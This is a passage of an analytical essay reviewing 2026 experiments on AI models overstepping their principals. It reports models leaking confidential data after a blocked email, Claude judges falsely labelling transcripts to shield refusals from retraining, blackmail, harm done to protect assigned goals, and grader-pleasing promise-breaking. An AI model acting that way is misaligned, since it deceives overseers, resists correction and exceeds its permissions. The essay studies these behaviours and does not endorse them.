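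Leaks to outsiders were rarer. Lynch and colleagues also placed models at a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result and whose leaders told the models to drop the matter. The thirteen models tested sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 total runs. That count excludes attempts to work through other people. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee, listed the remaining ways to reach outsiders, and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It also told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career.

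Byrnes's problem of telling advice from manipulation arises in these experiments. Lynch and colleagues could not reliably count cases of manipulation automatically, because many of the messages were reasonable on their own. The prompt may also have encouraged the model's behavior, since it instructed the model to do the right thing even when it was hard.

### False labels in a good cause

A simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives better evidence about motives. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's request on ethical grounds. The requests involved causing distress in AI models or running a surveillance system. Other models then judged whether Claude had followed the operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

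In one version of the prompt, the judge learned that its company would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train that behaviour out of future models. With this version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate was 16.7% when the company would instead train against transcripts labelled compliant, and 27.8% with no stated consequence. Reversing the consequence lowered Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

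The transcripts and the correct answers stayed the same, so these models must have chosen their labels partly for the effect on future training. Carlsmith hopes for models that reject a false statement simply because it is false, and the Claude judges often lacked this kind of honesty. They gave their principal a false report to protect ethical refusals.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, largely because the model declined to give a label in most calls. Declining openly leaves the principal in charge, which a false label doesn't. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a false label in 26.7% of calls under the original definition, even when it had an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original test (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). However, the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that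 Claude models tend to defend, so other models might fail in the same way over other values.

### What an assigned goal does

A model can also overstep to pursue a goal its principal gave it. In tests from 2025, models assigned a goal such as serving American interests blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied this kind of choice more systematically in one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

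Researchers paired 14 goals with 18 harms, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. In each of the 252 pairs, the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. In separate comparisons, the model chose which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. The researchers used these answers to score each goal and each harm. The two scores together explained about 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts, compared with 23% for goal scores alone and 30% for harm scores alone.

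The effects of the goal's importance and the harm's severity were roughly additive, so a more important goal made Qwen more willing to do harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was. These effects explain only just over half the variation in its choices, and some harms may have had more weight than their scores suggest. Even so, Qwen's choices look much more like a trade-off than the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues want for shutdown.

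How often the model chose harm depended heavily on the setting. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into fictional workplaces, where the model chose harm 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence and 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, the model did harm in 45.3% of runs if it was told in the prompt that harm was the only way to keep the goal, and in 25.4% if it had to work that out from open messages. If it also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8%.

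The last figure is the most realistic, but in 84% of those runs the model never reached the choice between achieving its goal and avoiding harm. Of the runs in which it did choose, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable agent would presumably find the messages more often, so this model's low rate of harm may be partly due to incompetence.

### Teaching ethics through advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that ethical training made a model less likely to overstep in the situations they tested, even if ethical concern can also cause overstepping. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when it acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas. They then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training.

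| Extra training | Misconduct in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that training | about 1% |
| Conversations in which Claude advises users on their own dilemmas | near zero |
| The same conversations without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

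In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude has no tools and takes no action itself. Training on these conversations worked about as well as training on the largest set of temptation examples, even though the conversations were very unlike the test and used about 1/28 as much data. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training directly on temptations like those in the test improved the test results but did not improve the audit results as much.

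In another experiment, indirect training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

This is good evidence that a model can learn ethical reasons in one setting and apply them in another. It is weaker evidence that benevolence is safe, because the training also taught respect for human control. Claude's constitution gives human oversight high priority, and much of the advice was about not evading oversight. The most effective temptation examples came from a prompt that combined honesty, respect for rules and leaving the final decision to humans. After the advice training, one model facing replacement reasoned that the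 company's new leaders had different priorities and that this was "their right".

The dilemmas also tempted Claude to do things that almost everyone would condemn, so they didn't test whether it would do something arguably good without permission. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and the five such models that Lynch and colleagues placed in the AI experiment still interfered in 2 to 13 of 20 runs each. Without a copy that lacked this training to compare in the same scenario, we can't tell whether the training reduced that kind of interference, increased it or had no effect.

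### Pleasing the grader

Christiano's argument starts from an agent that already follows its overseer's preferences. But companies train much of a model's helpfulness by having an automated grader score its work, and the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards rather than what users want. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which party a model is trying to please. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks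 they believe the grader prefers, their beliefs about the grader are driving the choice. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. It usually identified the right party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of training, using versions without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, a fictional European law. When the choice was between two of these alternatives to the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

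Because punctuation is harmless, another test used honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents had reversed these preferences. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

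The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Such a model would look trustworthy on a test it recognized as a test of honesty. It might also respect its principal's wish for control only when it believed the grader rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues point out that this motive gives the model no guidance where there is no grader, which is also where the principal can least easily check what it does.

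These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because safety training may have changed it. The trend was also weaker in some coding tests than in others, and the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking. But the pattern also appears in other models, and learning to cheat seems to make a model give more weight to the grader's preferences in general. When the researchers examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the version trained to cheat and 2 in the original.

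### Following instructions that cost something

Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, tested compliance much more directly, with a version of the psychologist Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiment. A model can take a reward now or wait through 15 rounds. In one test, taking earns one marshmallow and waiting earns two, and the user tells the model to take the reward. In the other, taking at the start earns one marshmallow every round, waiting earns only three in total, and the user tells the model to wait. In both tests, obeying the user earns the model fewer marshmallows. The researchers ran each test 20 times on twelve models from six companies.

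Seven models mostly obeyed in both tests, and nearly always explained that they were following the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini mostly pursued the marshmallows instead of obeying in both. Claude Opus 4.6 often described the order to wait as a test or an attempt at manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take the smaller reward but always waited when told to. The last model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, seemed to disobey the order to wait, but in most of those runs it had misunderstood when the game ended.

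Bühler and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 can be stopped without being exploitable, which is close to what a developer would hope for in a corrigible but sensible assistant. But both models waited in all 40 of their trials, and a model that always waited, regardless of instructions, would get the same score. Running the second test with no instruction would show whether the models were responding to the user.

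It is also unclear whether a model that disobeys by refusing the smaller reward is protecting the user from a bad instruction or just maximizing its score. The prompt offers the marshmallows to the model, and the user has said plainly what they want. Bühler and colleagues gave the models no tools and tested only one kind of choice, so their results don't show whether the same models would let a user stop an expensive task halfway through.

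### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether a model trained to serve a principal oversteps less than an otherwise similar model trained to promote everyone's good, and no published experiment appears to do so.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come closest to testing this question. They took Mistral 7B, a small model trained only to be helpful, and trained copies of it on answers written under four constitutions. Three represented consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. The fourth described an AI that is subordinate to humans and takes its goals from them. Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half about ordinary help and half about harmful requests.

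The original model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. All four constitutions lowered that rate, even when the examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. With a broad mix of examples, the virtuous model was the safest and the subordinate model the least safe. The subordinate model also learned its intended outlook less clearly, and it hedged a great deal when asked whether it agreed with statements about deferring to authority.

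These results suggest that deference may be harder to teach through examples than virtue, at least in a small model. They don't show which model would exceed its authority, because Del Pinal and colleagues measured harmful answers and stated beliefs but gave the models no tasks to carry out. The subordinate constitution also directs the AI towards the good of humanity, so it doesn't describe service to a single principal.

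A direct comparison would need at least four copies of one model, trained on the same requests and the same amount of data. Two would serve a principal and two would serve everyone. In each pair, one copy would try to do as much good as possible and the other would stop at a reasonable amount, as in the four combinations set out for Forethought's proposal. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a practical way to do this, in which three open models were trained to take on eleven characters, each from a list of about ten first-person statements. One of those characters puts the flourishing of humanity above everything else, and researchers could write a matching list for an assistant devoted to its principal.

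The constitutions would also need identical rules about deception, lawbreaking and deference. Otherwise, the helpful copy might show restraint because of a rule that the benevolent copy never received. The researchers could leave these rules out in one round of training and add them to every copy in the next, which would show how much of the restraint comes from the motive and how much from the rules. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to check that each copy had learned whom to serve and wasn't just pleasing the grader.

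The choice of scenarios could easily decide the result. When a company hides a crime, a benevolent model has a reason to overstep but a loyal one has little. The reverse is true when the model has a chance to make its principal richer. Each test should therefore include both reasons to overstep, as in these examples with Alice's assistant.

| Limit on the assistant | Overstepping for Alice | Overstepping for others |
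|---|---|---|
| A budget | It books spare rooms in case hers falls through. | It pays for a room for a delegate who uses a wheelchair. |
| An order to stop | It goes on haggling over her rate. | It goes on looking for a room for the other delegate. |
| Private files | It reads her old emails to learn her tastes. | It sends her employer's accounts to a regulator. |

For every run, the researchers should record whether the model spoke up, refused, acted openly without permission or acted in secret. They should count separately the runs in which it never noticed the temptation, since Qwen's low rate of harm in the mailbox came mostly from such runs. They should also record how well the model did the job, because it could avoid overstepping by doing nothing.

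Experiments should also vary how much the assistant knows about Alice. If it asks her less often as it learns more about her, the problem of fully updated deference affects trained language models as well as mathematical models. If it keeps asking about decisions she wants to make herself, even when it can predict her answers, it has learned something closer to the respect for her control that Christiano describes. Repeating the tests on larger models and at later stages of training would show whether that respect weakens as models become more capable.

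The researchers should write the scenarios before training the models, so that they can't tune the scenarios against one copy. They would also need many more than 20 runs. If a model oversteps in 2 runs out of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, and distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 runs of each model.
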